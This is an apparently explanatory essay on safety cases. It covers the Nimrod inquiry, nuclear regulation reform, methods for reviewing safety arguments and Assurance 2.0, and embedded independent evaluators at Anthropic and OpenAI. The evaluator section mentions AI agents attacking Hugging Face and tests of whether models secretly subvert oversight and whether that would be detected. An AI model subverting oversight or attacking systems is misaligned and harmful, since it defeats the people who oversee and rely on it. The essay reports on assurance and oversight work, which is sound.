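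Lord Cullen had already heard several similar complaints at the inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash, and Haddon-Cave quotes some of them. A senior railway inspector told Cullen that using outside consultants to produce safety cases was "completely ineffective". A former inspector, Major Holden, said that auditors followed paper trails and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate. In 2008 Tim Kelly, one of the developers of Goal Structuring Notation, published a list of seven traps in writing safety cases. One was the "apologetic" safety case, which engineers write after the design is fixed, when they can only explain why each defect is acceptable. Another was the false confidence that a large, colourful diagram can create.

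Haddon-Cave wanted the ministry to keep safety cases but write them in-house, shorten them and rename them "risk cases". The new name would remind the people writing them to manage risk, not assume safety. In a December 2009 statement, *Nimrod Review*, he welcomed the ministry's acceptance of 80 of the 84 recommendations. The ministry rejected the other four, including the new name.

The ministry rejected the new name because it thought the change would cause confusion and that it could achieve the same aim without one, according to the MAA External Audit Panel's *MAA Progress Against Haddon-Cave Recommendations*. It accepted the principle that front-line staff should help write the cases, and it adopted Haddon-Cave's proposed definition, "reasonable confirmation that risks are managed to ALARP", for use with the old name. The decision had little to do with the content of risk cases, so it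 is weak evidence against the ones that some researchers now propose for AI.

The reforms were easier to adopt than to check. The Military Aviation Authority (MAA) began work as an independent regulator in April 2010 and published new rules on safety cases. About two years later, the MAA External Audit Panel reviewed progress and recorded that operators and maintainers were increasingly involved. But it did not examine in detail whether anyone had shortened the safety cases or made them consistent. Nor did it establish whether the ministry's buyers could now question their contractors, although the Nimrod team's inability to do so had been one of the main failures.

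The Military Aviation Authority reports that its later audits found a poor understanding of how to develop and use a robust safety case, especially when bringing new aircraft into service. Safety cases were too often stores of evidence with no argument connecting it. These findings led the authority to commission a study, which reported in October 2016, ten years after the accident.

Whitehead, Jun and Waterson studied RAF personnel after the Review, first in 2010–2011 and again in 2016, using interviews, focus groups, observation and documents. In the early period, they found that fear of litigation, risk aversion, a "can-do" culture, habitual rule-breaking and a shortage of safety expertise slowed change. Leadership, publicity and training helped. Fear of litigation is a particular problem for safety cases because it gives authors a reason to leave out the doubts that would make the document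 useful.

### The nuclear "safety case reset"

The British government is now trying to correct some of the same faults in the nuclear industry, but its main concerns are cost and delay. *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (Fingleton, 2025) reported that Britain had become the most expensive country in the world for building nuclear projects. John Fingleton's taskforce considered complex, risk-averse regulation central to the problem. It described a system in which regulators and companies can excuse a poor result by showing that they followed the process. It also acknowledged that the industry has an excellent safety record and widely trusted regulators.

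Recommendation 5 of the taskforce's report calls for a "safety case reset". In its summary, the taskforce says safety cases should return to their "original purpose" as documents for the dutyholder's use, not "a paper exercise for regulatory approval". Lord Cullen also gave priority to the dutyholder's use. But the claim about original purpose is doubtful for nuclear power, because the 1965 licensing law made safety cases part of the relationship between operators and the regulator from the start.

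The government agreed in March 2026 that nuclear safety cases had become too detailed, and ONR has since shortened its guidance. It is too early to see any effect on the safety cases.

The evidence for the diagnosis is hard to check. Fingleton's taskforce visited sites, held workshops and twice called for evidence, but it chose not to cite individual responses so that people could speak openly, so readers can't compare a complaint about excessive detail with the safety case that prompted it. Many of the people it consulted build or operate nuclear plants and would benefit from lighter regulation. They may still be right, but a regulator needs to know which detail is useless before removing it.

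Peter Bishop of Adelard, who has worked with nuclear regulation for decades, commented on the taskforce's interim report in *Nuclear regulations in transition* (Bishop, 2025). He agreed that the report made some valid points, including that operators are reluctant to challenge the regulator, and said he had never seen one do so. But he had seen the regulator reject a design that would have let a less critical system alter the behaviour of a more critical one. Operators and regulators might have called the requirement that ruled out this design disproportionate if they had judged it only by the time it took.

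Bishop is more concerned about the shortage of people who understand both nuclear plants and safety arguments. Britain built few plants for decades, so few engineers gained this experience, and new reactor designs have now increased the demand for those who have it. Bishop recommends building a series of plants to one design, which the regulator would license once, so that assessors would examine only the site and its surroundings for each later plant. This proposal would reduce the assessment per plant, even though Adelard sells assessment services to the industry.

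#### Would shorter safety cases help?

The Nimrod safety case suggests that shortening a document can fix only some of its faults. Of the twelve faults Haddon-Cave identified, cutting would directly address excessive length, and careful cutting could also bring the main hazards forward, simplify the language and lower the cost. It would not involve maintainers in the process or make auditors look at the aircraft. The most dangerous statements in the Nimrod case were also short, so even a five-page version could have kept the sentence about a fire-suppression system that did not exist.

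Length may still have contributed. QinetiQ's representatives signed without reading the reports, and people are more likely to read five pages than several volumes. A maintainer at RAF Kinloss who received a five-page summary would probably have noticed that the statement about the duct was wrong, but that benefit would come as much from who read the document as from its length.

Authors who shorten a safety case may cut the wrong things. If the engineer at Mill Lane reduced the safety case to a single page, it would certainly include the claim that the barrier closes within 20 seconds, but it might omit the note that all 400 timed closures took place in summer. Without that note, a regulator who received only that page would have no reason to ask about frost. Cullen's advice at Ladbroke Grove avoids this problem. He thought a safety case need not contain every assessment if it identifies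 the methods used and where to find the details. The main document can then be short, and an assessor can still check anything in it.

Nobody appears to have tested whether shorter safety cases improve understanding. ONR could do so by giving some assessors a long version of a case and others a short one, then comparing how many planted errors each group finds and how well each can explain the main hazards.

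### Do safety cases make systems safer?

Nimrod shows that a safety case can fail, but not whether safety cases are worthwhile on average. Their best-known sceptic is Nancy Leveson, an American expert on system safety. After the Deepwater Horizon disaster, she examined how regulators use safety cases and argued that people who set out to show that a system is safe are prone to *confirmation bias*, the tendency to notice evidence that supports what they already believe. She also found few rigorous studies of whether safety cases work, and asserted that some industries that had adopted them, such as offshore oil, had much higher accident rates.

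Peter Wilkinson, a consultant who had worked on Britain's offshore safety regime and then helped design Australia's, replied to Leveson's paper in a detailed review named after it, *The use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*. He objected that Leveson gave no source for the claim about accident rates and that published North Sea data did not support it. The objection is fair, but the data do not show that safety cases reduced accidents either. The series he cites begins in the late 1990s, several years after the safety case regime began, so it cannot be used to compare accident rates before and after the change.

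Wilkinson accepted that confirmation bias is a problem but answered that a strong regulator exists to counter it. In Britain and Australia, regulators challenge each offshore safety case rigorously before accepting it. The Nimrod case partly supports this answer. Military aviation had no independent regulator until 2010, so nobody with authority over the ministry had to be convinced. But an independent adviser signed off on the safety case without reading it, which shows that Wilkinson's safeguard works only if reviewers have the time, skill and will to challenge what they are given. If the nuclear reset weakened the regulator's challenge, it would weaken the main protection against the bias that Leveson describes.

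Leveson also compared safety cases with the American nuclear submarine programme, which relies on prescriptive rules. Wilkinson replied that one navy operates a few similar classes of submarine, whereas dozens of companies operate offshore installations that differ in design, equipment and risk. Detailed rules suit the submarines much better than the installations. Wilkinson added that prescriptive regulators have the same problem of proof, since they have to assume that anyone who follows the rules will be safe.

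Wilkinson's weakest argument is that Nimrod had a "seriously flawed safety case model" and so reveals little about good regimes. The model was certainly flawed, but if supporters exclude every failed safety case as not a proper one, no accident could ever count against the method. A fair test would have to include all the safety cases that organisations produce, including the bad ones.

#### What the studies found

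The main study both sides discuss is a 2003 literature review by the consultancy Vectra on the perceived benefits and disadvantages of Britain's safety case regime. As Wilkinson quotes it, Vectra found good support for the view that the rules improved the identification and control of hazards. Some organisations had never before examined their operations in such a structured way. Views were more mixed on whether safety culture improved, and some companies questioned whether the benefits justified the cost. These findings are encouraging, but they record people's opinions, which can be wrong. In 2005 the Nimrod team would probably have reported that its flawed safety case was a success.

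In 2017 Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill published a broader study for NASA, *Understanding What It Means for Assurance Cases to "Work"*. They surveyed more than 50 sources, interviewed nearly a dozen practitioners, and set out the evidence for and against seven claimed benefits of assurance cases. This makes the claims easier to test. But a survey of existing sources cannot make up for the lack of controlled comparisons, and practitioners who have spent their careers on assurance cases are likely to believe in them.

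Researchers compared the use of safety cases in six British industries for a health care study. The comparison can show that industries with experienced regulators use safety cases differently from those without, but not how many patients or passengers safety cases have saved.

Habli, Alexander and Hawkins propose studying safety cases in three steps. Researchers would first establish what an organisation needs from safety assurance and in what circumstances. They would then develop a theory of how a safety case is supposed to meet those needs, including the intermediate steps and what each looks like when it goes well or badly. Only then would they choose methods for measuring whether the safety case works and is worth the cost. For the Nimrod, one need was to find places where fuel could meet a hot surface. An intermediate step would be for people who maintain the aircraft to inspect each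 bay, and a researcher could observe whether they did so and what they found.

### Why the question remains open

Major accidents are so rare that even a large benefit from safety cases would be hard to detect. Suppose an offshore platform without a safety case has a major accident once in 1,000 years on average, and safety cases halve that rate. Over a decade, 200 platforms would average two accidents without safety cases and one with them. But by chance, about 26% of decades with safety cases would have two or more accidents, and about 41% of decades without them would have one or none. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a standard statistical test, researchers would need about 54 accidents. Two groups of 200 platforms, one with safety cases and one without, would take roughly 180 years to have that many.

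Minor injuries are much more common than major disasters, but Wilkinson notes that the number of workers who lose time to injuries does not track the risk of a major disaster. A company can prevent falls on stairs very effectively and still have a dangerous gas system.

Researchers also lack a convenient comparison group, because regulators have usually required safety cases from a whole industry at once, often after a disaster and together with other reforms. Britain, for example, began requiring offshore safety cases after the Piper Alpha explosion killed 167 people. If accidents then fell, the cause could have been the safety cases, the other reforms, newer equipment or the fear that followed the disaster. Accident rates also tend to fall after an exceptionally bad year even if nobody changes anything.

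The available examples are unrepresentative because companies and armed forces rarely publish their safety cases, so outsiders mostly see the ones that an inquiry has exposed. Few people would have learned that hazard H73 was open and unclassified if 14 people had not died. Successes are even harder to find, because when an engineer discovers a hazard while writing a safety case and removes it, there is no accident to investigate.

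With access to companies' records, researchers could count how often work on a safety case led engineers to change a design or procedure, and compare this with the results of spending the same money on inspections or tests. The count would need careful interpretation, because a team that finds few problems may have a sound design or may not have looked properly.

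## How is a safety argument reviewed, and what do reviewers miss?

QinetiQ signed off the Nimrod safety case without reading the reports, but assessors who do read a safety case also miss faults. In 2007 Tim Kelly of the University of York published a four-step method for reviewing an argument, which SCSC later reprinted in its standard for Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). The assessor works out what the argument is, checks that it is well formed, checks that the author has said enough to judge it, and then tries to defeat it. This order saves effort because an assessor who starts by attacking the argument may have misread it.

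### The four steps on a flawed argument

Suppose that a chain of pharmacies wants an AI model called Fern to answer customers' questions about medicines. Its engineers submit this argument:

1. Fern is safe to use in our pharmacies, because it does not give dangerous advice.
2. It does not give dangerous advice, because its filter works.
3. We know that the filter works, because Fern does not give dangerous advice.
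4. Testers asked Fern 500 questions, and none of its answers was dangerous.
5. A pharmacist is available at all times.

The assessor draws the argument as a diagram to understand it, and asks what each statement supports. Statement 5 has no obvious place in the diagram. It could mean that the pharmacist checks every answer before a customer sees it, or only that the pharmacist is in the shop. If the pharmacist checks every answer, Fern could make many mistakes without hurting anyone. The engineers explain that customers can ask for the pharmacist, but the pharmacist does not see Fern's answers.

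An argument is well formed if each claim could be true or false, each line of reasoning ends in evidence, and no claim supports itself. Statements 2 and 3 fail this check because each is the only support for the other. The assessor can notice this circular reasoning without knowing about medicines, and a computer program could find it in a GSN diagram. The engineers delete statement 3 and rely on the test instead.

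The argument is now well formed but still too vague to judge. Statement 4 leaves out who wrote the questions, who marked the answers and what "dangerous" means. The engineers reply that pharmacists wrote the questions and marked the answers, and that an answer is dangerous if it could put a healthy adult in hospital. These details don't make the argument stronger, but the assessor can now see which points to challenge.

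Many of a pharmacy's customers are not healthy adults, so the definition leaves out the people Fern is most likely to harm. The test questions also include details that customers may leave out. A pharmacist who writes a question about ibuprofen knows to mention that the patient takes warfarin, a blood thinner, because the combination can cause bleeding. A customer may not mention it, and Fern may then give advice that is fine for most people but dangerous for that customer. The test is also small, so after 500 answers with no dangerous ones, the assessor can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 0.6%. If customers ask 10,000 questions a day, that would allow up to 60 dangerous answers daily.

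Each of these doubts is a defeater, and some newer methods require authors to record every defeater along with their answer to it. The assessor found them by knowing about pharmacies and statistics, not by studying the diagram. Yuan and Kelly similarly argue that notations such as GSN help authors set out an argument but do little to help reviewers challenge it. They look to *dialectics*, the study of argument as an exchange between people, for a better way to review arguments.

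### Fallacies in real safety cases

For *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* (2006), Greenwell, Knight and colleagues tested whether real safety cases contain faulty reasoning. They collected eight public safety arguments and chose three that people without expert knowledge of the industry could follow. Two of the researchers read each argument separately, marked reasoning they thought was faulty, and then agreed on which marks to keep.

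| Safety case | Part reviewed | Faults found by A | Faults found by B | Found by both | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reducing the vertical distance between aircraft over Europe | 9 pages of GSN | 15 | 18 | 4 | 29 |
| Storing radioactive waste in the Opalinus Clay, Switzerland | 22 pages of prose | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Managing all European airspace as one system | 2 pages of GSN | 10 | 8 | 4 | 14 |

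The most common fault in the first safety case was evidence that did not bear on the claim. One claim was that there was enough direct evidence that the flight-crew training design was valid. Three of the four supporting statements were only that various parts of the training had been specified. A crew could complete a fully specified course and still not learn to fly safely at the new distances.

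The argument in the safety case for all European airspace was that the whole was safe because each region was safe. It did not cover the handover of aircraft between controllers in neighbouring regions. Both reviewers noticed this fault, which resembles assessing frost and faster trains separately at Mill Lane.

Both reviewers found the waste-store argument the most convincing of the three, although it depended on the claim that the clay would remain stable for at least ten million years. Reviewer A objected that there was no evidence for the statement that the analysis treated uncertainties conservatively. Reviewer A also marked a third passage as faulty, but the two reviewers later agreed that its reasoning was sound.

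#### How far the reviewers agreed

Only 8 of the 45 faults, or 18%, appear on both reviewers' lists. In the first safety case, each reviewer marked two passages as ambiguous or misleading, but not the same two. Greenwell and colleagues used two reviewers to find more faults, not to measure agreement. Part of the difference arose because the first safety case repeated one faulty inference many times, and reviewer B marked every instance while reviewer A marked only the first few.

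The overlap gives a rough estimate of how many faults both reviewers missed. Reviewer A noticed 8 of the 26 faults on B's list, or about 31%. If A noticed the same share of all the faults, A's total of 27 implies that the three cases contained about 88, nearly twice as many as the two reviewers found together. Without the type of fault that A stopped marking, A noticed 4 of B's 11 faults and found 22 altogether, which implies a total of about 60. The two reviewers found 29 of these, again about half. These estimates depend on a handful of shared faults and assume that all faults are equally easy to notice, but a regulator who relies on a single careful reader should still expect that reader to miss many faults. A second reader is expensive, so some researchers are testing whether a language model could do the job, as in *LLMs as Judges* (2025).

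#### The taxonomy

To help reviewers who have no training in logic, Greenwell and colleagues combined five general lists of fallacies and removed those unlikely to appear in a safety case. They sorted the remaining 33 into eight groups by the kind of argument in which each occurs, so a reviewer reading a statistical argument can go straight to the mathematical fallacies. The examples here come from Mill Lane.

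| Group | Fault | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Circular reasoning | The author assumes the conclusion | The closing time is adequate, because "adequate" means what this barrier achieves |
| Diversionary arguments | Irrelevant material hides a weak claim | Forty pages on the warning lamps surround one line on the detectors |
| Fallacious appeals | The author cites an irrelevant authority or custom | Other railways have bought this barrier |
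| Mathematical fallacies | The author misuses statistics | The 400 timed closures all took place in summer |
| Unsupported assertions | The author gives no evidence | Nobody has reported a missed train, so the detectors miss none |
| Anecdotal arguments | The claim holds in some situations but perhaps not others | The barrier closed in time for yesterday's express |
| Omission of key evidence | Something necessary is missing | The engineer never considers frost and faster trains together |
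| Linguistic fallacies | The wording misleads | The barrier closes "promptly" |

Whether some of these are faults depends on work the author may have done but not described. According to Greenwell and colleagues, arguing that a danger does not exist because nobody has found it is a fallacy only if nobody has searched thoroughly. If the Mill Lane engineer had compared the detectors' records with a month of video and found no missed trains, the same sentence would be reasonable.

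Greenwell and colleagues' list of 33 fallacies leaves out fallacies of deliberate deception, because they assumed that people who write safety cases do not try to deceive anyone. It also leaves out wishful thinking, because a writer is very unlikely to put it on paper. In the Nimrod safety case, BAE Systems hid the number of unfinished hazards from its customer, and everyone involved assumed that the aircraft was "safe anyway". A reviewer who checked for all 33 fallacies could have missed both the deception and the wishful thinking.

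The method also cannot reveal a false claim in a valid argument. Greenwell and colleagues set out to judge only the form of each argument, and they chose cases that outsiders could follow. The statement that the Nimrod's bay had a fire-suppression system was false but contained no fallacy. A reviewer would have had to look in the bay, or ask someone who worked there, to discover the error.

### Are diagrams easier to review than prose?

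Supporters of GSN often say that people understand a diagram better than a written argument. *Model Based System Assurance Using the Structured Assurance Case Metamodel* (2019) lists better comprehension as the key benefit companies have experienced from GSN. The reasoning is that engineers may write unclear, badly organised text, so the people who have to agree on a safety argument understand it differently. But a company's experience is weaker evidence than a test of what its engineers understood from the diagram and from the text.

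Habli, Alexander and Hawkins describe how the researcher Patrick Graydon tried to turn claims about the benefits of safety cases into testable hypotheses. Each hypothesis was that one form of argument gives a certain kind of reader more of a certain benefit than an alternative does. For example, one could test whether regulators find more faults in an argument drawn as a diagram than in the same argument written as prose. Habli and colleagues object that the result may also depend on the type of system and the organisation, which the hypothesis leaves out. They also doubt that senior managers would pay for the same assurance work twice so that researchers could compare the results.

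Reviewers in the Greenwell study found 43 faults in 11 pages of GSN and two in 22 pages of prose. This unplanned comparison is not a fair one, because the two European safety cases were preliminary and the subjects and authors were different. Diagrams may also make weak steps easier to see, since every arrow is an assertion that one box supports another. If so, the higher count would be a point in the diagrams' favour. Greenwell and colleagues planned controlled trials with students and professional engineers, but only to test whether the taxonomy, rather than the use of diagrams, helps reviewers find faults.

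### What an outside assessor can add

An assessor's position affects what a review can achieve as much as the method does. Suppose one of the railway's own engineers discovers the frost problem at Mill Lane a week before the crossing opens. Reporting it means disappointing the manager who decides on the engineer's next promotion, a worry that an *independent* assessor does not have.

An assessor's independence helps little if they see only what the railway chose to write. At Mill Lane, the assessor has to see the dates in the log itself to discover that nobody timed a closure in winter.

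An assessor who can delay the opening of a railway crossing can insist on winter tests before any cars use it. Without that power, the assessor can only recommend the tests, and the railway can promise to do them later. Britain's nuclear inspectors are independent, can ask for the underlying documents and can withhold permission. But an assessor with these advantages may still not understand the system. Habli and colleagues list an imbalance in skills between developers and assessors as a known weakness of safety cases.

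The imbalance is especially large for frontier AI, because most people who know how to build these models work for the companies that sell them. Until recently, outside evaluators mostly tested a finished model shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have prevented that year's attack by OpenAI's AI agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on a company's procedures, such as whether it monitors every use of a model, and nobody can assess those by testing the model alone. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began to let evaluators work inside their companies.

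### METR at Anthropic

The nonprofit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) had already been reviewing Anthropic's risk reports. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that there was a very low risk that its model Claude Opus 4.6, or a weaker one, would cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. Part of its evidence was a survey about how its staff used the model. In a review published in May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also criticised the survey's small sample, framing and coarse questions. More fundamentally, Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research a great deal before automating it completely.

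METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, based on its own tests of the model and the absence of any public report that the model had automated a key field of research. It would probably have disagreed if it had relied on Anthropic's evidence alone. A reviewer who could only accept or reject the conclusion would have had to accept it, and nobody would have learned that Anthropic's argument for it was inadequate.

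The terms of these reviews varied. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed part of the August report for METR. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and could not compare it with the records behind it. Anthropic had the right to veto publication but did not use it. It also redacted nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

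On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had begun to give a METR team "employee-like access". The company wrote in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it wanted evaluators to understand its systems as well as it does. Six METR employees received company equipment, a workspace and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero (2026) emphasises in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings. The company can, however, require narrow redactions of sensitive information.

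#### A factor of two

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes METR's first large assessment under closer access, which looked at how much AI is speeding up AI research at Anthropic. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it for eleven weeks, from August to late October. They interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free use of Anthropic's models.

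METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate relied partly on a combined index of test scores, which had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before. Other reasonable ways of analysing the index gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI had caused most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%.

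Anthropic's public risk report in August had described the acceleration differently, stating that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". News outlets, including Benzinga in *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), repeated this. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version of the report was less definite. It gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but also thought the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report.

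In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models that existed on 15 July was low. But METR thought those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

The public wording may have been literally true, since 1.97 is less than 2, but a reader could not tell whether Anthropic meant 1.2 or 1.97. Kelly's third step can expose this fault. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. The uncertainty in METR's own estimate is also much larger than the difference between 1.97 and 2, so nobody could have been sure whether the company was above or below a threshold of exactly two. An assessor who had only the public report might have asked for the number, but needed the private report to see how close it was to two.

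#### What readers still cannot see

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, as METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other AI developers move faster, which is a real danger if the risk being assessed is fast progress. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, though some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they concealed.

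Readers can therefore learn what METR concluded, but they cannot repeat most of its reasoning. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. An outside expert might prefer a different one but has no way to argue for it. When Anthropic announced the arrangement, Hugging Face's policy chief, Irene Solaiman, said that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

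People who cannot check the evidence rely heavily on METR's competence and independence. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR is understaffed and not meaningfully independent. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges thinks an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also objects that Anthropic could take away any authority METR has over it.

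METR's later reviews answer part of this criticism, since METR publicly criticized Anthropic on a sensitive question less than two months after Gyges wrote. They do not answer the point about authority. An evaluator who wants to keep its access has a reason to be gentle, and outsiders cannot tell whether it held anything back. In the Greenwell study, two trained readers found different faults in the same nine pages of diagrams, so a second team with the same access might find things at Anthropic that METR missed.

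### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026. Like METR, the other three are research organisations that study the behaviour or inner workings of AI models. Each has its own task and terms. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* set out their terms in some detail. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's descriptions of the METR and Goodfire agreements.

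| Assessor | Task | Access and publication |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | Sets its own priorities within that run; a second assessment, of monitoring, is planned |
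| Transluce | Judge the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks from early December; may read safety case documents |
| Goodfire | Examine the inside of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers; will publish some findings |

These assessors can check evidence that outsiders have rarely seen. Transluce may read a model's unedited reasoning, many records of earlier training and test runs, and the safety case documents. It can compare a claim in a safety case with the tests meant to support it, and might find, for instance, that a test of deception misses an obvious kind of lie.

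Reviewers can miss how much one piece of evidence depends on another. Apollo Research will assess four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting oversight, that strong tests do not provoke subversion, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. If the claim about detection is false, the claims about tests and internal use lose most of their support, because the people looking for subversion might not have recognised it. An assessor who checked each claim separately and found reassuring results for three of them might overestimate the strength of that evidence.

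#### Talking to employees

In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators "employee-like access". Transluce says its access is not comparable. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements and the choice of assessors, but thinks the agreements fall short of Altman's promise and that Goodfire's role looks much like contract work.

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors have very narrow access and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). None can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo Research, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantial conversation. Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo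 can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo may disclose the refusal.

OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Confirming informal remarks before publication is reasonable, because an employee can be wrong. But requiring approval for conversations harms a review more than it may seem to, because an assessor who speaks only to people on an approved list is likely to meet those who already know about the safety case and agree with it. Nobody had thought to ask the mechanics and aircrew at RAF Kinloss, who could have corrected the Nimrod safety case.

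#### Publication and delay

OpenAI can ask its assessors to redact confidential information and to delay publication. According to Apollo Research, OpenAI is not allowed to ask for a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. Transluce will disclose which requests for access OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

The largest gap concerns models that OpenAI uses internally but has not released. Transluce will have access to at least one such model but may not publish any results about it. Internal models are often a company's most capable, and some of the most serious risks may arise while only its staff are using them. The complete findings, including those about unreleased models, go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

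The terms Transluce published do not allow it to delay a model's training or release. If OpenAI rejects a request for access or insists on a redaction, Transluce can appeal to the company's executives and then to the committee. If it finds that a safety case rests on a worthless test, it can tell the same people, who decide whether to delay the model.

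## How much confidence can an argument justify?

An assessor who has dealt with the faults in a safety argument still has to decide how strongly to believe its conclusion. Bloomfield and Rushby introduced a method for this in *Assurance 2.0* (2020). Authors who follow it use only a few kinds of reasoning step, justify each step, and record every doubt along with their answer to it. Some also express their confidence as a probability, which has been much more controversial.

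### The steps of Assurance 2.0

In most safety cases, the author can connect claims in any way that seems convincing. *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) limits these connections to five kinds, called blocks. A block usually has a *side-claim*, a statement that must be true for the connection to hold. The Mill Lane argument could use all five kinds of block.

| Block | Use at Mill Lane | Side-claim |
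|---|---|---|
| Concretion: make a vague claim precise | "The crossing is protected" becomes "the barrier is down before any train arrives" | The precise claim captures what "protected" means |
| Decomposition: split a claim into parts | Consider frost, faster trains, and both together | The parts cover every hazard, alone and in combination |
| Calculation: work out one value from others | 40 seconds of travel minus 20 seconds of closing leaves 20 seconds | These are the worst values that can occur |
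| Substitution: replace a claim with one about something else | "It closed within 20 seconds in 400 tests" supports "it closes within 20 seconds in service" | The tests covered the conditions in service |
| Evidence incorporation: connect a claim to evidence | The log supports "it closed within 20 seconds in 400 tests" | The log is complete and the timer was accurate |

The original Mill Lane argument went straight from the log to the claim that the barrier closes within 20 seconds. Under Assurance 2.0, the engineer first claims only what the log shows, then argues separately that the result applies to the barrier in service. An engineer who has to write down that the tests covered the conditions in service has a good chance of noticing that all 400 took place in summer.

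The supporting claims and the side-claim must together guarantee the claim above them. If they only make it likely, Bloomfield and Rushby argue, the author has either made a mistake or left out a claim, and the gap could hide a danger. The conclusion is still uncertain because the evidence and side-claims are, but a reader can see where the uncertainty is. Software can check that the blocks connect properly, but people still have to judge whether the side-claims are true.

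Authors and assessors then search for defeaters. Suppose an assessor attaches the doubt "frost may slow the barrier" to the claim about closing time. Until someone answers the doubt, that claim and every claim that depends on it, including the top-level claim, count as unsupported. If winter tests show that the barrier still closes within 20 seconds, the engineers have refuted the defeater. They keep it on record for anyone who later has the same doubt.

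If the barrier takes 26 seconds in frost, they have confirmed the defeater and must change the crossing or the argument. The main claim may still be true, since the barrier would close in time at the current speed limit, so a confirmed defeater normally makes the claims above it unsupported, not false. An author can also argue for a claim by refuting its *exact* defeater, which is the claim's direct opposite.

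The search ends when the argument is *indefeasible*, meaning that people have considered objections so thoroughly that they are confident no remaining doubt would change the decision. This standard is demanding, and assessors have no rule for establishing that the search was thorough enough. Some researchers have suggested counting resolved doubts instead. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (Diemert, Shortt and Weber, 2024) describes one such count, *Baconian probability*, in which "9|10" means that nine of ten defeaters have been resolved. But the count doesn't reflect how much each doubt matters, so a Mill Lane case at 9|10 would be worthless if the unresolved doubt was that the detectors miss trains.

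#### Accepting the doubts that remain

People writing a safety case may leave a doubt unresolved if they can justify treating the risk as small enough. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) sorts doubts into four grades. A *significant* doubt poses too much risk on its own and has to be resolved. A *minor* doubt is tolerable on its own, but a large number of them might not be. For example, a program that checks software may leave warnings that people have to review by eye, and ten of these might be acceptable when a hundred would not. A group of minor doubts is *manageable* if its combined risk stays below the limit. A *negligible* doubt is harmless even if it occurs many times.

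The assessor can record an overall judgement in a sentencing statement, as Bloomfield and Rushby call it in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (2022). *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) gives a template for AI, in which the signatory declares, with reasons, that they understand the system and the decision, can follow the reasoning from evidence to claim, have explored doubts, and have identified what evidence could disprove the claim. QinetiQ's approval of the Nimrod safety case shows that a signature can mean little. The reasons are more useful than the signature, because an assessor who has not read the case will find it hard to say what would disprove it.

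### Weighing evidence

People can draw the wrong conclusion from accurate evidence. During the Second World War, the US Army Air Force counted bullet holes in returning aircraft to decide where to add armour. There were 1.73 holes per square foot in the fuselage and 1.11 in the engines, which seemed to favour armouring the fuselage. The statistician Abraham Wald realised that the survey included only aircraft that had survived. Most of those hit in the engines had not come back, so the engines needed the armour. Bloomfield and Rushby use this story to show why authors should separate measurements from the conclusions they want to draw.

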